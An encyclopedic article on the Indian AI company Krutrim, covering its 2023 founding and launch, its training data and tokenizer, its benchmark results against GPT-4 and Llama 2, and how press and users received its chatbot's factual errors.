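# Krutrim: the founding and December 2023 launch of Bhavish Aggarwal's "India's own AI"

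## How Krutrim was founded and why Aggarwal said India needed its own AI

Krutrim, whose name is Sanskrit for "artificial", is an Indian artificial intelligence company that Bhavish Aggarwal founded in 2023. On 15 December 2023 he presented its first large language model in Bengaluru as "India's own AI", and six weeks later the company announced funding at a $1 billion valuation. Aggarwal, born in 1985, studied computer engineering at IIT Bombay, worked for Microsoft's research lab in India and co-founded the ride-hailing firm Ola Cabs in 2010. In 2017 he founded the scooter maker Ola Electric, and he was still its chairman and managing director in October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Bhavish Aggarwal backs Ola Electric rights issue with own 4.32% stake* (2026).

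A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This ability lets it answer questions and write. A component called the tokenizer splits text into tokens. The choice of tokenizer matters a good deal in India, because one designed for English breaks a Hindi or Tamil word into many fragments.

Aggarwal insisted at the launch that Krutrim was neither a wrapper nor "a little bit of fine-tuning", according to Analytics India Magazine's *Ola Unveils ChatGPT Clone, Calls it Krutrim*. A wrapper needs no training, because it passes users' questions to another company's model and presents the answers as its own. Fine-tuning comes after pre-training, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns from raw text. Developers fine-tune an existing model, their own or somebody else's, by training it further on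 a smaller, chosen set of examples.

### The founding and Altman's remark

The usual story of Krutrim's origin starts with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. At an Economic Times event in New Delhi on 7 June 2023, Rajan Anandan, a former head of Google India, asked Altman where an Indian team of three very good engineers could build something substantial in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. The team's hypothetical budget was $10 million per engineer according to Analytics Drift, but $10 million in total according to Inc42's *Can Bhavish Aggarwal's Krutrim Take On ChatGPT With Its GenAI For India*. Altman replied that it was "hopeless" to compete with OpenAI on training such models and that the engineers shouldn't try.

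Altman was answering a question about a small team with a small budget. At the same event he called "some nationally funded AI effort" a good idea, according to Phartiyal (2023), *OpenAI's Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research*. Outlook Business' *Ola's Krutrim in Crisis* later broadened his remark into a claim that India shouldn't aspire to make foundation models. On a visit in February 2025, Altman suggested that people had taken the comment out of context, though he still thought it expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-training, Storyboard18 reported.

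The Indian technology community took Altman's remarks badly. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, announced plans for a proprietary LLM right afterwards. Aggarwal said an Indian company would one day prove Altman wrong. On a later podcast, he summed up Altman's message in Hindi as "Tumse na ho payega" ("you won't be able to do it"), a line he hoped to deliver in Silicon Valley himself.

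Aggarwal had already registered Krutrim when Altman made the remark, although Sil writes in *Can Bhavish Aggarwal Drag Ola Krutrim Out Of The Rut?* that he set about incorporating it in the weeks and months afterwards. BQ Prime's *Ola Founder Bhavish Aggarwal Establishes New Firm For Potential AI Ventures* cites Ministry of Corporate Affairs data that give 5 April 2023 as the registration date of Krutrim SI Designs. siliconindia's *Ola Founder Bhavish Aggarwal Registers New startup, Expected To Focus On AI* (2023) cites the same ministry but gives 15 April. Both dates precede the remark, and siliconindia already expected the firm to work on AI when it published its article on 2 June, five days before Altman spoke.

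The new company had paid-up capital of 100,000 rupees (about $1,200) and two directors, Aggarwal and Tenneti Venugopala Krishnamurthy. Inc42's *Bhavish Aggarwal's Krutrim SI Designs Bags $24 Mn Debt Funding* describes Krishnamurthy as a long-time board member of Ola's parent company.

The start date of the technical work is less certain. Aggarwal told reporters after the launch that work on the model had started "roughly a year ago" (Das, 2023, *Ola CEO unveils AI model Krutrim, but details sketchy*). That points to about December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT appeared and months before the company existed. He also said that chip design was six to eight months along, which fits a start between April and June 2023. But in February 2025 he wrote on X, in a post quoted by Verdict, that "we've been working on AI for a year". That would put the start in early 2024, after the launch, though he may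 have been speaking loosely. Analytics India Magazine assumed that Krutrim had built the model in three months and gave no basis for the figure. The company's registration is the only firm date. It rules out Altman's remark as the cause of the founding, though the remark may well have shaped how Aggarwal sold the company.

### The launch of 15 December 2023

Aggarwal held the event on the Ola campus in Bengaluru. He prompted the model to welcome the guests in English, write a poem in Tamil, compose an ode to the monsoon in Bengali and produce code, according to the Bangkok Post. Users could speak to it as well as type. Aggarwal said it could understand 22 Indian languages and write in 10, and that it was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Krutrim published no technical documentation for these figures.

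Besides this base model, Aggarwal promised a larger multimodal one, Krutrim Pro, which would take in images and sound as well as text. He said a single algorithm would learn from all of these together, whereas other developers trained separate models for text, speech and vision.

The company gave dates for nearly everything. The table draws on launch reports from the Bangkok Post, D'Cruze (2023) (*'India's own AI' Krutrim unveiled by Ola CEO Bhavish Aggarwal*), Bhandari (*Ola Introduces Krutrim, India's Own Multi-Lingual AI*) and BW Disrupt (*Ola Founder Bhavish Aggarwal Unveils Startup Krutrim*). An API lets other companies' software use the model.

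| Promise | Date given | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for people who signed up | In batches through December 2023 | BW Disrupt |
| Base model open to everyone | January 2024 | D'Cruze |
| APIs for all developers | February 2024 | Bhandari |
| Krutrim Pro | January to March 2024 | Bhandari |
| Prototype servers | Mid-2024 | Bangkok Post |
| Krutrim's own chip | 2025 | BW Disrupt |
| Start of server production | End of 2025 | Bangkok Post |

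Reports differ on what the company planned to do by the end of 2025. Its text, which Bhandari reproduces, refers to "a roll out production roadmap by the end of 2025". The Bangkok Post took this to mean that production would start by then, while BW Disrupt took it to mean that only the roadmap was due. Reports also differ on how far the Ola companies already relied on the model. The Bangkok Post described it as widely deployed there for voice chat, sales calls and support emails, but the company's text mentions only plans to use it.

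Whether Krutrim was India's first depends on the category, and sources name different ones. In the launch text, the company called itself the first in India to build "the complete AI computing stack". The Bangkok Post called the product India's first multilingual LLM. In the team's own paper, *Krutrim LLM*, Kallappa, Kamble and colleagues (2025) called it "India's first and premier Large Language Model", with no qualifier.

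Krutrim was not the first Indian company with a language model for Indian languages. The start-up Sarvam had released OpenHathi, a Hindi model, earlier the same week, and another start-up, CoRover, had BharatGPT, which covered more than twelve Indian languages. The IT services company Tech Mahindra was preparing Project Indus, an open-source model for Hindi dialects, for early 2024. Panday and Samdub observe in *Promises and Pitfalls of India's AI Industrial Policy* that most such efforts were built on foreign models such as Meta's Llama, as OpenHathi certainly was. Krutrim may still have been the first Indian company to pre-train a multilingual text-generating model from scratch, but that claim rests on Aggarwal's word that the model was not a fine-tuned version of an existing one.

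### The case for an Indian model

Aggarwal's central complaint was about language. He said that developers train the world's models largely on English, and that these models can't capture India's culture because language is "the vehicle for cultural values, context, and ethos". There is good evidence for the linguistic part of this argument. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 models with some ability in Indian languages and fourteen papers that evaluate such models. It found a significant gap between English and Indian languages, both in understanding text and in writing it.

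The cultural half is much harder to test. Vaidya and colleagues warn that most of the evaluation datasets are direct translations of English ones, so a model may score well and still fail on questions that need social or cultural knowledge. The launch demonstration also did little to test it, because an ode to the monsoon shows only that a model can write Bengali, and a fluent foreign model could have produced one.

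Proving that a cultural gap exists would not settle how to close it. Nandan Nilekani, the Infosys co-founder behind India's biometric identity system, has argued for collecting good Indian data and using it to fine-tune smaller open-source models, as Panday and Samdub report. Kallappa and colleagues object that the Indian models made this way mostly handle one or two languages and lack knowledge of India. That is a fair description of the field in late 2023, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning would still fall short with more and better data, and Aggarwal's case for starting from scratch depends on that.

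At the launch, Aggarwal also criticized an American company that talked of building AI "democratically". If such companies meant it, he told Inc42, their data would be proportional to population: "About 20% of the data in these models should be Indian". Because it isn't, he said, the models produce a caricature of India, "even in something as basic as an Indian woman's saree".

India has about 18% of the world's people, but no count of its languages' share of the web comes close to that. Kallappa and colleagues put the share of Indic languages in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages on which many developers train, at 1%. Vaidya and colleagues, adding up ten languages, get 0.47%. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that Hindi, Bengali and Urdu together account for about 6% of all web pages, though for little more than 1% of those on the million most visited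 sites. Bengali and Urdu also have many speakers outside India.

Population share is still a doubtful standard. Aggarwal didn't define "Indian" data. The Common Crawl figures are the right comparison if he meant text in Indian languages. If he meant text from or about India, the figures leave out everything Indians write in English, so the true gap is smaller. His complaint about sarees was about images rather than text, and he conceded in the same interview that Krutrim had no image model yet.

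Another problem with the rule is that how well a model handles Tamil depends on how much good Tamil text it has seen, and a fixed share can be plenty or very little, depending on the total. Within India, the rule would give Hindi, with some 528 million speakers, more than five times as much text as Bengali, with 97 million. Small languages such as Santali would get almost none, and the evaluations that Vaidya and colleagues reviewed show performance dropping most sharply in such languages. Krutrim's engineers seem to have recognized the problem, since they write that they kept "substantial representation" of each Indic language. A rule of equal service, under which a model should work about as well for a Tamil speaker as for an English speaker, would express the democratic idea better. It would set a target for results and let the engineers choose the mix of data.

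It is also unclear whether so much text exists. If 1% of a web archive is Indic, a developer who wants to raise that to 20% without new text must either discard about 96% of everything else or repeat every Indic page about 25 times, and a model learns less from each repetition. Reaching 20% would take more than 50 repetitions starting from 0.47%, or about four starting from OBDILCI's 6%. New text is hard to find, because even widely spoken languages can have little text online. Hindi has the third most speakers of any language but ranks 62nd by number of Wikipedia articles. Kallappa and colleagues point to oral traditions and to local material that nobody has digitised.

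Sarvam met the same shortage when it built a later model, and it used synthetic data, or program-generated text, to assemble 2 trillion tokens. Synthetic data can fill a quota, but if the model that generated it learned mainly from English, it may carry the slant that Aggarwal objected to. He said that Krutrim had obtained some proprietary datasets through partnerships but gave no details. A 20% share looks possible for one company that seeks out Indic text and limits other text, but most of the text needed for every large model in the world to reach that share doesn't exist.

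Aggarwal called Western AI prohibitively expensive for India and promised an "India-first cost structure". Tokenization offers a sound technical argument for his point about cost. AI companies commonly charge by the token, and computing time also rises with the number of tokens. If a tokenizer splits a Hindi word into three tokens but uses one for its English equivalent, the Hindi speaker pays three times as much for the same message and waits longer for the answer. Krutrim trained its own tokenizer for English and Indic languages to reduce the number of tokens. But a foreign company can also build a better tokenizer, so this argument doesn't show that India needed its own AI. The launch reports don't give a price for Krutrim's service to compare with a rival's, and Aggarwal declined to give specifics when reporters asked about the processors behind the model.

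His most ambitious argument was that India must own the "full stack", by which Krutrim means models, cloud service, data centres and chips in one company. BW Disrupt reported that he likened AI to a soul, and chips and data centres to "the body in which it runs". The argument fit the government's priorities at the time. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for information technology, had recently said that India "must have our own sovereign AI", and Prime Minister Narendra Modi had announced a national AI mission days before the launch. The concern has some basis, because a country that rents its AI from abroad depends on foreign companies and their governments for price and access.

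The difficulty with Aggarwal's plan was hardware. Panday and Samdub describe India as far from able to manufacture GPUs, the processors used to train AI, and say the big Indian conglomerates were filling their data centres with chips from the American company Nvidia. Krutrim trained its own model on Nvidia's H100s. Chip design was the more plausible part of the plan, because about a fifth of the world's chip designers work in India, nearly all of them for foreign companies. But the plan left out fabrication, so even if it had succeeded completely, Krutrim would have depended on another company's factories. The plan is also hard to reconcile with the promise of low cost, because designing chips and building data centres takes a lot of capital before it saves any money, and a start-up with few customers cannot spread that expense widely.

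### Safety "grounded in an Indian perspective"

Aggarwal extended the argument to AI safety. He told Inc42 that Western concepts heavily influence the current debates, and that although Krutrim was designing its model with safety in mind, "the approach to safety will be grounded in an Indian perspective." A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign-policy think tank, describes a related view in India's later debate over a national AI safety institute. One camp believes that an institute "on India's terms" would help global cooperation and encourage other countries of the Global South to follow.

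Aggarwal gave very few details. The launch text has one sentence on safety, that the model "incorporates the latest techniques in safe AI to reduce inappropriate responses", and nothing in it is specific to India. He didn't say which Western concepts he rejected or how an Indian approach would differ from an American one in what it allowed or forbade. He also didn't say who would speak for India on questions such as religion and caste, on which Indians disagree sharply.

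One could make a sensible version of Aggarwal's argument for him. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply when the same request comes in Marathi, and a test designed in the United States may contain nothing about caste abuse. Researchers can measure both gaps, and the industry consortium MLCommons paid for the review by Vaidya and colleagues to help decide which Indian languages its safety benchmark should cover. Kallappa and colleagues later reported that Krutrim's safety training began with about 20,000 examples, and presented the model as favouring no religion or caste. Neutrality between religions and castes is a recognisably Indian concern, though most Western developers would accept the same standard.

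## What the model was trained on and whether the launch claims held

Outsiders could in principle check five of the launch claims. Two came from Aggarwal: that the model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and that it understood 22 languages and could write in 10. D'Cruze reported three more: that the training data held 20 times more Indic tokens than any other model's; that the model outperformed GPT-4 and Llama in Indic languages; and that it beat many open-source models trained on similar amounts of data on standard English tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag, BBH, PIQA and ARC.

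Most of the evidence came later, in two papers by Krutrim's own engineers. *A Novel Tokenization Strategy for Multilingual Indic Languages* (Kumar, Kakde and colleagues, 2024) describes the data and the tokenizer. Kallappa and colleagues described the model in February 2025, when the company also released its weights, the numbers learned in training, under the name Krutrim-1.

The papers may describe something better than what Aggarwal showed at the launch. According to Krutrim's model card, the page that accompanies the weights, training ran from October to November 2023 on text up to April 2023. Kumar and colleagues processed a web crawl from December 2023, after that training had ended. Kallappa and colleagues report separate results for a "launch version" and an improved one. If the papers contradict a launch claim, it was probably false at the launch too, but a claim they support may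 have become true only later.

### The training data

Kallappa and colleagues also give the figure of 2 trillion tokens, and say "hundreds of billions" of them were Indic. Most of the text was therefore not in Indian languages, and reports of 2 trillion Indian-language tokens were wrong. Neither paper gives an exact Indic count, so it is unclear whether the model met Aggarwal's own standard of 20%, or 400 billion tokens.

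The claim of 20 times more Indic tokens is harder to judge. Kumar and colleagues cite IndicCorp, a public collection with 8.8 billion tokens in 11 languages. Twenty times that is 176 billion, so the claim could be true compared with models trained on public collections. But nobody outside OpenAI can check it against GPT-4, because OpenAI hasn't published that model's training data. Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, so the same page can be several times as many tokens in one model as in another. The engineers didn't repeat the multiple in their papers and wrote only of the "largest known" Indic dataset.

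Kumar and colleagues' main source was Common Crawl, from which they processed 93 snapshots, about 7 petabytes in nearly 5.5 million files. Extracting clean text took 40 to 60 minutes per file, or roughly 4.5 million hours in total, which they spread over many rented servers. A language detector kept only English and 11 Indic languages, which left about half the data. Further filters removed gibberish, with limits set for each language. A Hindi page, for example, had to contain between 50 and 10,000 tokens.

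The engineers then removed duplicates, since about two-thirds of the pages in a typical snapshot had already appeared in earlier ones. They used MinHash, which reduces each document's set of short word sequences to a signature, here of 250 numbers. They split each signature into 25 bands of 10 numbers and treated two documents as possible duplicates if any band matched completely. For two documents whose sets overlap by a fraction *s*, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*¹⁰)²⁵. This is about 2% at an overlap of 0.5, 51% at 0.7 and almost 100% at 0.9, so the method catches near-copies and mostly leaves pages that are only similar. To avoid losing too much text, they compared documents only within batches of 10 million. Copies in different batches survived, so the final totals include some repetition.

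The table shows how many Indic documents Kumar and colleagues had before and after this cleaning. The shares are calculated from their figures.

| Language | Light filtering (millions) | After deduplication and all filters (millions) | Share of final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 108 | 51.2 | 62% |
| Bengali | 49.5 | 16.3 | 20% |
| Tamil | 33.6 | 5.1 | 6% |
| Malayalam | 14.3 | 2.7 | 3% |
| Marathi | 11.2 | 2.4 | 3% |
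| Telugu | 10.5 | 1.6 | 2% |
| Gujarati | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2% |
| Kannada | 6.2 | 1.1 | 1% |
| Punjabi | 5.1 | 0.69 | 1% |
| Odia | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| Assamese | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01% |

Hindi dominates the crawl, and its share rose from 44% to 62% after cleaning, which removed about half the Hindi documents but 85% of the Tamil and Telugu ones. Telugu has nearly as many speakers in India as Bengali but ended up with a tenth as many documents. Assamese has only about 10,000 documents, so it seems unlikely that the crawl gave every language the "substantial representation" that the engineers describe.

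The original table's caption calls these numbers tokens, while the text calls them documents. They must be documents, because 83 million tokens would be less than a thousandth of "hundreds of billions". Even so, 83 million documents would have to average 2,400 tokens each to reach 200 billion, which is long for a web page, so much of the Indic text probably came from elsewhere.

Scanned books and newspapers are the most likely source. For newspapers, Kumar and colleagues trained an image model to find the blocks of article text on a page, masked the headings, pictures and tables, and ran character-recognition software on the rest. They extracted text from PDFs of books, magazines and financial reports in a similar way. Aggarwal's case for an Indian model required this sort of local material. But the paper doesn't give the software's error rate or how many tokens the material yielded, and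 any misread words would have gone into the training data.

The length of the training passages mattered as well as the amount of text. Kallappa and colleagues noticed that the model could fail to learn a language if they trained it only on short passages, as happened with Hindi, or only on long ones, as with Gujarati.

The data also undercut the claim about 22 languages. The crawl filter had no category for 11 of the 22 languages that India's constitution lists, including Urdu, Nepali, Sanskrit and Santali. The model may have learned some of them from books or from related languages, and Kallappa and colleagues show an example of it writing Sanskrit. But more than a year after the launch, they still refer to "current support for 10 languages" and treat 22 as a future extension. The claim that the model could write in 10 languages is more believable, though Krutrim's website listed "Hindi,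 English, +8 Indian languages", so one of the 10 was English.

### The model and its tokenizer

Krutrim-1 has 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and handles up to 4,096 tokens at a time. The company says it trained the model from scratch, and the published figures are consistent with that. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. For 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, that comes to about 8.4 × 10²² operations, which is consistent with the 10²³ that Kallappa and colleagues report.

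The dates are plausible too. An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, a reasonable rate for such work, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Forty of them could have finished the training in two months. Krutrim AI Labs, the company's research arm, says training began in September 2023 rather than October. With either start date, Analytics India Magazine's guess of three months was about right for the training itself.

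The model's dimensions give better evidence against the suspicion that Krutrim had fine-tuned someone else's model. Krutrim-1 represents each token with a list of 4,608 numbers, while Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B both use 4,096, so Krutrim couldn't simply have loaded either model's weights and continued training. The files on Krutrim AI Labs' *Krutrim-1-instruct* page carry the label "mpt", the name of an open design from the American company MosaicML, but MosaicML's own 7-billion-parameter model also uses 4,096. Krutrim seems to have borrowed a foreign design, which is normal practice, and trained its own weights.

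The tokenizer looked like Krutrim's clearest technical success. Kumar and colleagues first trained a trial version, had linguists remove gibberish and foreign characters from its vocabulary, and then used it to clean the training text for the final version. In Odia, the final version needed 1.80 tokens per word, compared with 6.39 for OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer. The improvement in Hindi was much smaller, at 1.39 against 1.62. In English, Krutrim's tokenizer was slightly less efficient than GPT-4o's, at 1.48 against 1.33.

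But those figures are for a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and Krutrim-1's has about 70,000. Kumar and colleagues also tested the smaller size and found 1.94 tokens per word for Odia and 1.52 for English, which would still be a good result. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), a paper that introduces a competing tokenizer, reports that Krutrim-1's tokenizer averages 5.03 tokens per word across 11 Indian languages, whereas the company's own figures for the 70,000-token version average 2.1 across ten.

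Different test sentences are unlikely to more than double the count. Either Krutrim released a different tokenizer from the one it described, or one side measured it wrongly. If the outside figure is right, Krutrim-1 saved Indian users nothing compared with a foreign model such as Mistral's, whose later tokenizer averaged 4.87 on the same sentences.

### Indic languages and the GPT-4 claim

The claim to outperform GPT-4 was the boldest of the five and has the least support. Kallappa and colleagues don't compare their model with GPT-4 in any Indian language. Their tables compare it with GPT-3.5, an older and weaker OpenAI model, and a few Indian fine-tuned versions of Llama. Krutrim looks very strong against these. In Tamil, for instance, it scores 0.94 to GPT-3.5's 0.51 at judging whether a text is positive or negative.

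A year after the launch, Krutrim published a much less flattering comparison of Krutrim-1 with GPT-4o on the model card for the next model, Krutrim-2. The Indic results are averages over 11 languages, and the last column gives the approximate score for random guessing.

| Test | What the model must do | Krutrim-1 | GPT-4o | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicCOPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
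| IndicSentiment | Judge a text positive or negative | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| IndicXParaphrase | Judge whether two sentences mean the same | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| IndicXNLI | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

The comparison with GPT-4o isn't a direct test of the launch claim, because GPT-4o came out in May 2024. But Krutrim-1 scored barely above chance on IndicCOPA, so it could have matched the GPT-4 of December 2023 there only if GPT-4 had also scored near chance. GPT-4o also beat Krutrim-1 on the other 13 Indic tests on the model card. Krutrim-1 did better at translation, where it beat Mistral-NeMo, a larger European-American model with 12 billion parameters, in four of the five tests.

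The gap between the two sets of scores for the same model has at least two causes. In the 2025 paper, Kallappa and colleagues gave the model three worked examples before each sentiment question, while the later test gave none. The two evaluations also scored IndicCOPA differently. The later test counted correct choices, which is normal for a question with two options. Kallappa and colleagues used BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. It suits translation, where many wordings are acceptable, but in a multiple-choice test a wrong option on the same subject can still score well. Krutrim's BERTScore results on IndicCOPA were between 0.83 and 0.89.

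Another reason to distrust the paper's Indic tables is that someone almost certainly copied a row into the wrong one. In each of seven languages, GPT-3.5 has the same score for translation as for recognising paraphrases, although the first is a BERTScore and the second is a percentage of right answers. The Krutrim-1 model card reproduces most of the same results but omits GPT-3.5 from only these two tests.

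The paper's text also contradicts its tables. Kallappa and colleagues claim that Krutrim leads GPT-3.5 by more than 0.8 in Tamil and Telugu sentiment, but their table shows a lead of about 0.4. They also say Krutrim is better at paraphrasing in every language except Bengali, yet the table shows it ahead in Bengali, 0.91 to 0.72. These errors don't change the verdict on GPT-4, but they make the claimed wins over GPT-3.5 unreliable too.

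Krutrim later wrote that its first model "left a lot to be desired for its users" and blamed the model's small size and limited training.

### The English tests

The claim about English holds up better, but only in part. Kallappa and colleagues tested the model against the chat version of Llama 2 7B, a fair comparison because the two have a similar number of parameters and amount of training text. The table shows results on the tests named at the launch, with a column for the weights Krutrim later released. BBH is a set of especially hard tasks from BIG-Bench, and the company published a score only under the name BIG-Bench. The averages are recalculated from the individual results.

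| Test | Llama 2 7B chat | Krutrim in the 2025 paper | Krutrim-1 as released |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.472 | 0.510 | 0.495 |
| HellaSwag (likely next events) | 0.754 | 0.743 | 0.740 |
| BIG-Bench (mixed hard tasks) | 0.359 | 0.348 | 0.330 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 0.760 | 0.780 | 0.773 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.517 | 0.587 | 0.557 |
| Average of all 16 tests | 0.545 | 0.561 | 0.545 |

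Krutrim beat Meta's Llama 2 on three of the five tests and narrowly lost on HellaSwag and BIG-Bench. Over all 16 tests, the version in the paper won 10. Kallappa and colleagues report averages of 0.569 for Krutrim and 0.552 for Llama 2, slightly higher than their individual scores support, but the lead is about the same. The released version won nine tests and tied on average. Matching Llama 2 was a respectable result for a new team's first model.

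The paper compares Krutrim with only one other model in English, so the result was not a win over "numerous" open models. Kallappa and colleagues left out Mistral 7B, which was already available at the launch, because, they said, its developers had used far more computing power and data. That exclusion fits the wording of the launch claim, but the claim was less useful to a developer choosing a model in December 2023, who could have downloaded Mistral 7B for free.

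The English tests also show that the model was weak in mathematics and programming. Krutrim scored 0.06 in simple arithmetic, against 0.16 for Llama 2. In Krutrim's later comparison, Krutrim-1 solved 7% of a set of school maths problems and none of the programming problems in a standard test, even with ten attempts at each. A score of zero can mean that the testing software failed to read the answers, but it is still hard to reconcile with the launch demonstration, in which Aggarwal had the model write code.

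### Errors and safety training

Kallappa and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model gave false information in about 33% of its answers to factual questions. When a question contained a false premise, the model accepted it about 14% of the time. In response, they connected the model to web search and fine-tuned it again on examples that taught it to answer only from retrieved pages, point out mistakes in the question and decline when the pages held no answer.

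They then compared versions on real questions from users. The launch version answered 68.67% correctly and 18.93% wrongly, and gave no relevant answer to the rest. A later version got 79.13% right and 7.47% wrong. The share without a relevant answer hardly changed, so the error rate fell because the model got more questions right, not because it declined more often. Two search-based chatbots, which the paper doesn't name, got 80.87% and 77.43% right. Krutrim's own staff marked the answers, and the paper doesn't give the number of questions, so the comparison with rivals deserves some caution. The launch version's error rate is more credible, since the company had little reason to exaggerate it.

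For safety, the engineers used direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. They began with the roughly 20,000 safety examples and added other topics later. They found that the model lost some of its language ability unless they balanced the languages in this data.

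Kallappa and colleagues publish no safety scores, so the effect of this training is unknown. The released model may not have received it at all, since its model card lists only ordinary fine-tuning.

One outside study bears on Aggarwal's promise of safety from an Indian perspective. In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) asked four American and four Indian models, including Krutrim, to rate how harmful various remarks about disabled people were, then compared their ratings with people's. The American models overestimated the harm and the Indian ones underestimated it. All eight were more tolerant of the same abuse in Hindi than in English, and all explained the harm in Western terms. At least on this subject, having an Indian developer did not guarantee that a model would reflect an Indian understanding of harm.

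### Independent tests of Krutrim-2

Outsiders have tested Krutrim-2, the successor released in February 2025, more thoroughly than the launch model. Krutrim-2 has 12 billion parameters and uses Mistral-NeMo's architecture. Krutrim describes its own pre-training for the model but doesn't make clear whether it started from Mistral-NeMo's weights. According to NVIDIA's *India Enterprises Serve Over a Billion Local Language Speakers*, Krutrim was developing the model "using Mistral NeMo 12B", which suggests that it started from those weights. If so, Krutrim had moved towards the approach Aggarwal dismissed at the launch.

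*BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on about 10,000 questions in English, Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia. The questions covered facts, maths, reasoning and language, and scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Instructions in English | Instructions in the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| Krutrim-2 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Mistral-NeMo 12B | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Google's Gemma 3 12B | 0.31 | 0.27 |
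| Alibaba's Qwen3 8B | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Krutrim-2 clearly beat Mistral-NeMo and roughly matched Gemma, but it lost to Qwen, a smaller Chinese model, partly because Qwen was far better at maths. Krutrim-2's score held steady when the instructions switched to Indian languages, while the other three models' scores dropped. It also did slightly better than Gemma and OpenAI's open models on facts about India, but worse on general facts. This is the best independent evidence that Krutrim's Indian data was useful. However, a Google model translated the questions, and people checked only about a tenth of them.

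By 2026 the company had published little more information. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, looked for results in eight areas and found Krutrim-2 scores in three: general knowledge, coding and Indic languages. For Indic languages, they relied on BharatBench, a test Krutrim had designed itself.

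## How the press, users and technologists received it

When Krutrim launched in December 2023, nobody outside the company could use the model. Journalists had only Aggarwal's presentation and a short demonstration, and many relayed his claims. Bangkok Post's *AI chatbots move beyond English* called the model open-source, fourteen months before Krutrim released its weights. Inc42's *Can Bhavish Aggarwal's Krutrim Take On ChatGPT* described the 2 trillion tokens as "impressive" and as the most Indian data yet used in training, although most of those tokens turned out not to be in Indian languages.

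The newspaper Mint was more careful, describing the details as "sketchy" in its headline. Das noted in the article that 2 trillion tokens was roughly what OpenAI, Meta and Google used for their large models. But Krutrim had released no technical documentation and hadn't made clear where its data came from or how businesses would adopt the model.

Analytics India Magazine went further and asked whether Krutrim was real. It doubted that anyone could build a model from scratch in three months, when Elon Musk's xAI had needed four for Grok and Indian start-ups had taken longer just to adapt existing models. It complained that Aggarwal had disclosed neither the training data nor the number of GPUs, and said the demonstration "hardly looked convincing". It concluded that the launch looked like "a marketing gimmick in an attempt to secure additional funds". Yet the magazine stated as fact in the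 article's subheading that Krutrim was better than GPT-4 in various Indic languages.

Aggarwal had already denied on stage that Krutrim was "just a wrapper" and said his team was "changing the math and the algorithms" to suit Indian languages. BW Disrupt reported that he gave no details about the company's GPUs beyond indicating that it had a substantial number.

The three-month figure was the weakest part of the magazine's case. Aggarwal himself said work had begun about a year earlier. The comparison with Grok also weakens that case. Grok-1 has 314 billion parameters, about 45 times as many as Krutrim-1, so if xAI could build it in four months, building a far smaller model in three is not surprising. But neither company had published those sizes in December 2023. The magazine's best point was therefore its complaint about disclosure, because any engineer who knew the model's size and the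 number of chips could have checked the timing in a few minutes.

### The public beta

Krutrim opened its chatbot to the public on 26 February 2024, about a month later than it had promised at the launch. Aggarwal called it "our first generation product" and asked for feedback, according to BestMediaInfo's *Ola founder Bhavish Aggarwal unveils AI chatbot Krutrim* (2024). In a post quoted by CDO Magazine, he warned that there would be some hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), "but much lower for Indian contexts than other global platforms".

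Users soon found many factual errors. NDTV collected screenshots in which the chatbot gave the date as 15 October 2021 and said that the West Indies had won the 1983 Cricket World Cup, when India had beaten them in the final. The chatbot also told one user that Hillary Clinton had defeated Donald Trump in 2014, and another that China had won the 1983 cup by beating Australia.

These are different kinds of mistake. The United States held no presidential election in 2014, and the question about China was leading, so in both answers the model went along with a false premise. The wrong date is weak evidence of what the model knows, because a language model has no clock and developers normally supply the date in hidden instructions. The wrong answer to the plain question about 1983 is the hardest to excuse, because few events in Indian sport are better known.

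Bose (2025) reports in *Everyone's asking DeepSeek tough questions. Spare a thought for Indian Krutrim AI* that the chatbot also struggled to say who killed Mahatma Gandhi, who was India's first woman prime minister and who formed the government in 2014. These errors look bad for Aggarwal's promise but don't refute it, because he was comparing Krutrim's error rate with those of foreign chatbots, and people share wrong answers far more often than right ones. A fair test would put the same Indian questions to Krutrim and its rivals, but no such test appeared.

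The closest thing to a test of Aggarwal's claim is the company's own later comparison, in which Kallappa and colleagues found that the launch version's error rate was just below one rival search chatbot's 19.17% and far above another's 6.13%. They didn't report results for Indian subjects separately, so there is still no evidence for the claim.

Krutrim's language support also fell short of its advertising. Krutrim promised on its website to support all 22 of India's constitutionally listed languages, including Assamese and Kashmiri, but to answer in only 10, according to Firstpost's *What is Krutrim AI, India's ChatGPT alternative?* (2024). Aggarwal's post advertised "over 10 Indian languages" but named only six, along with English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

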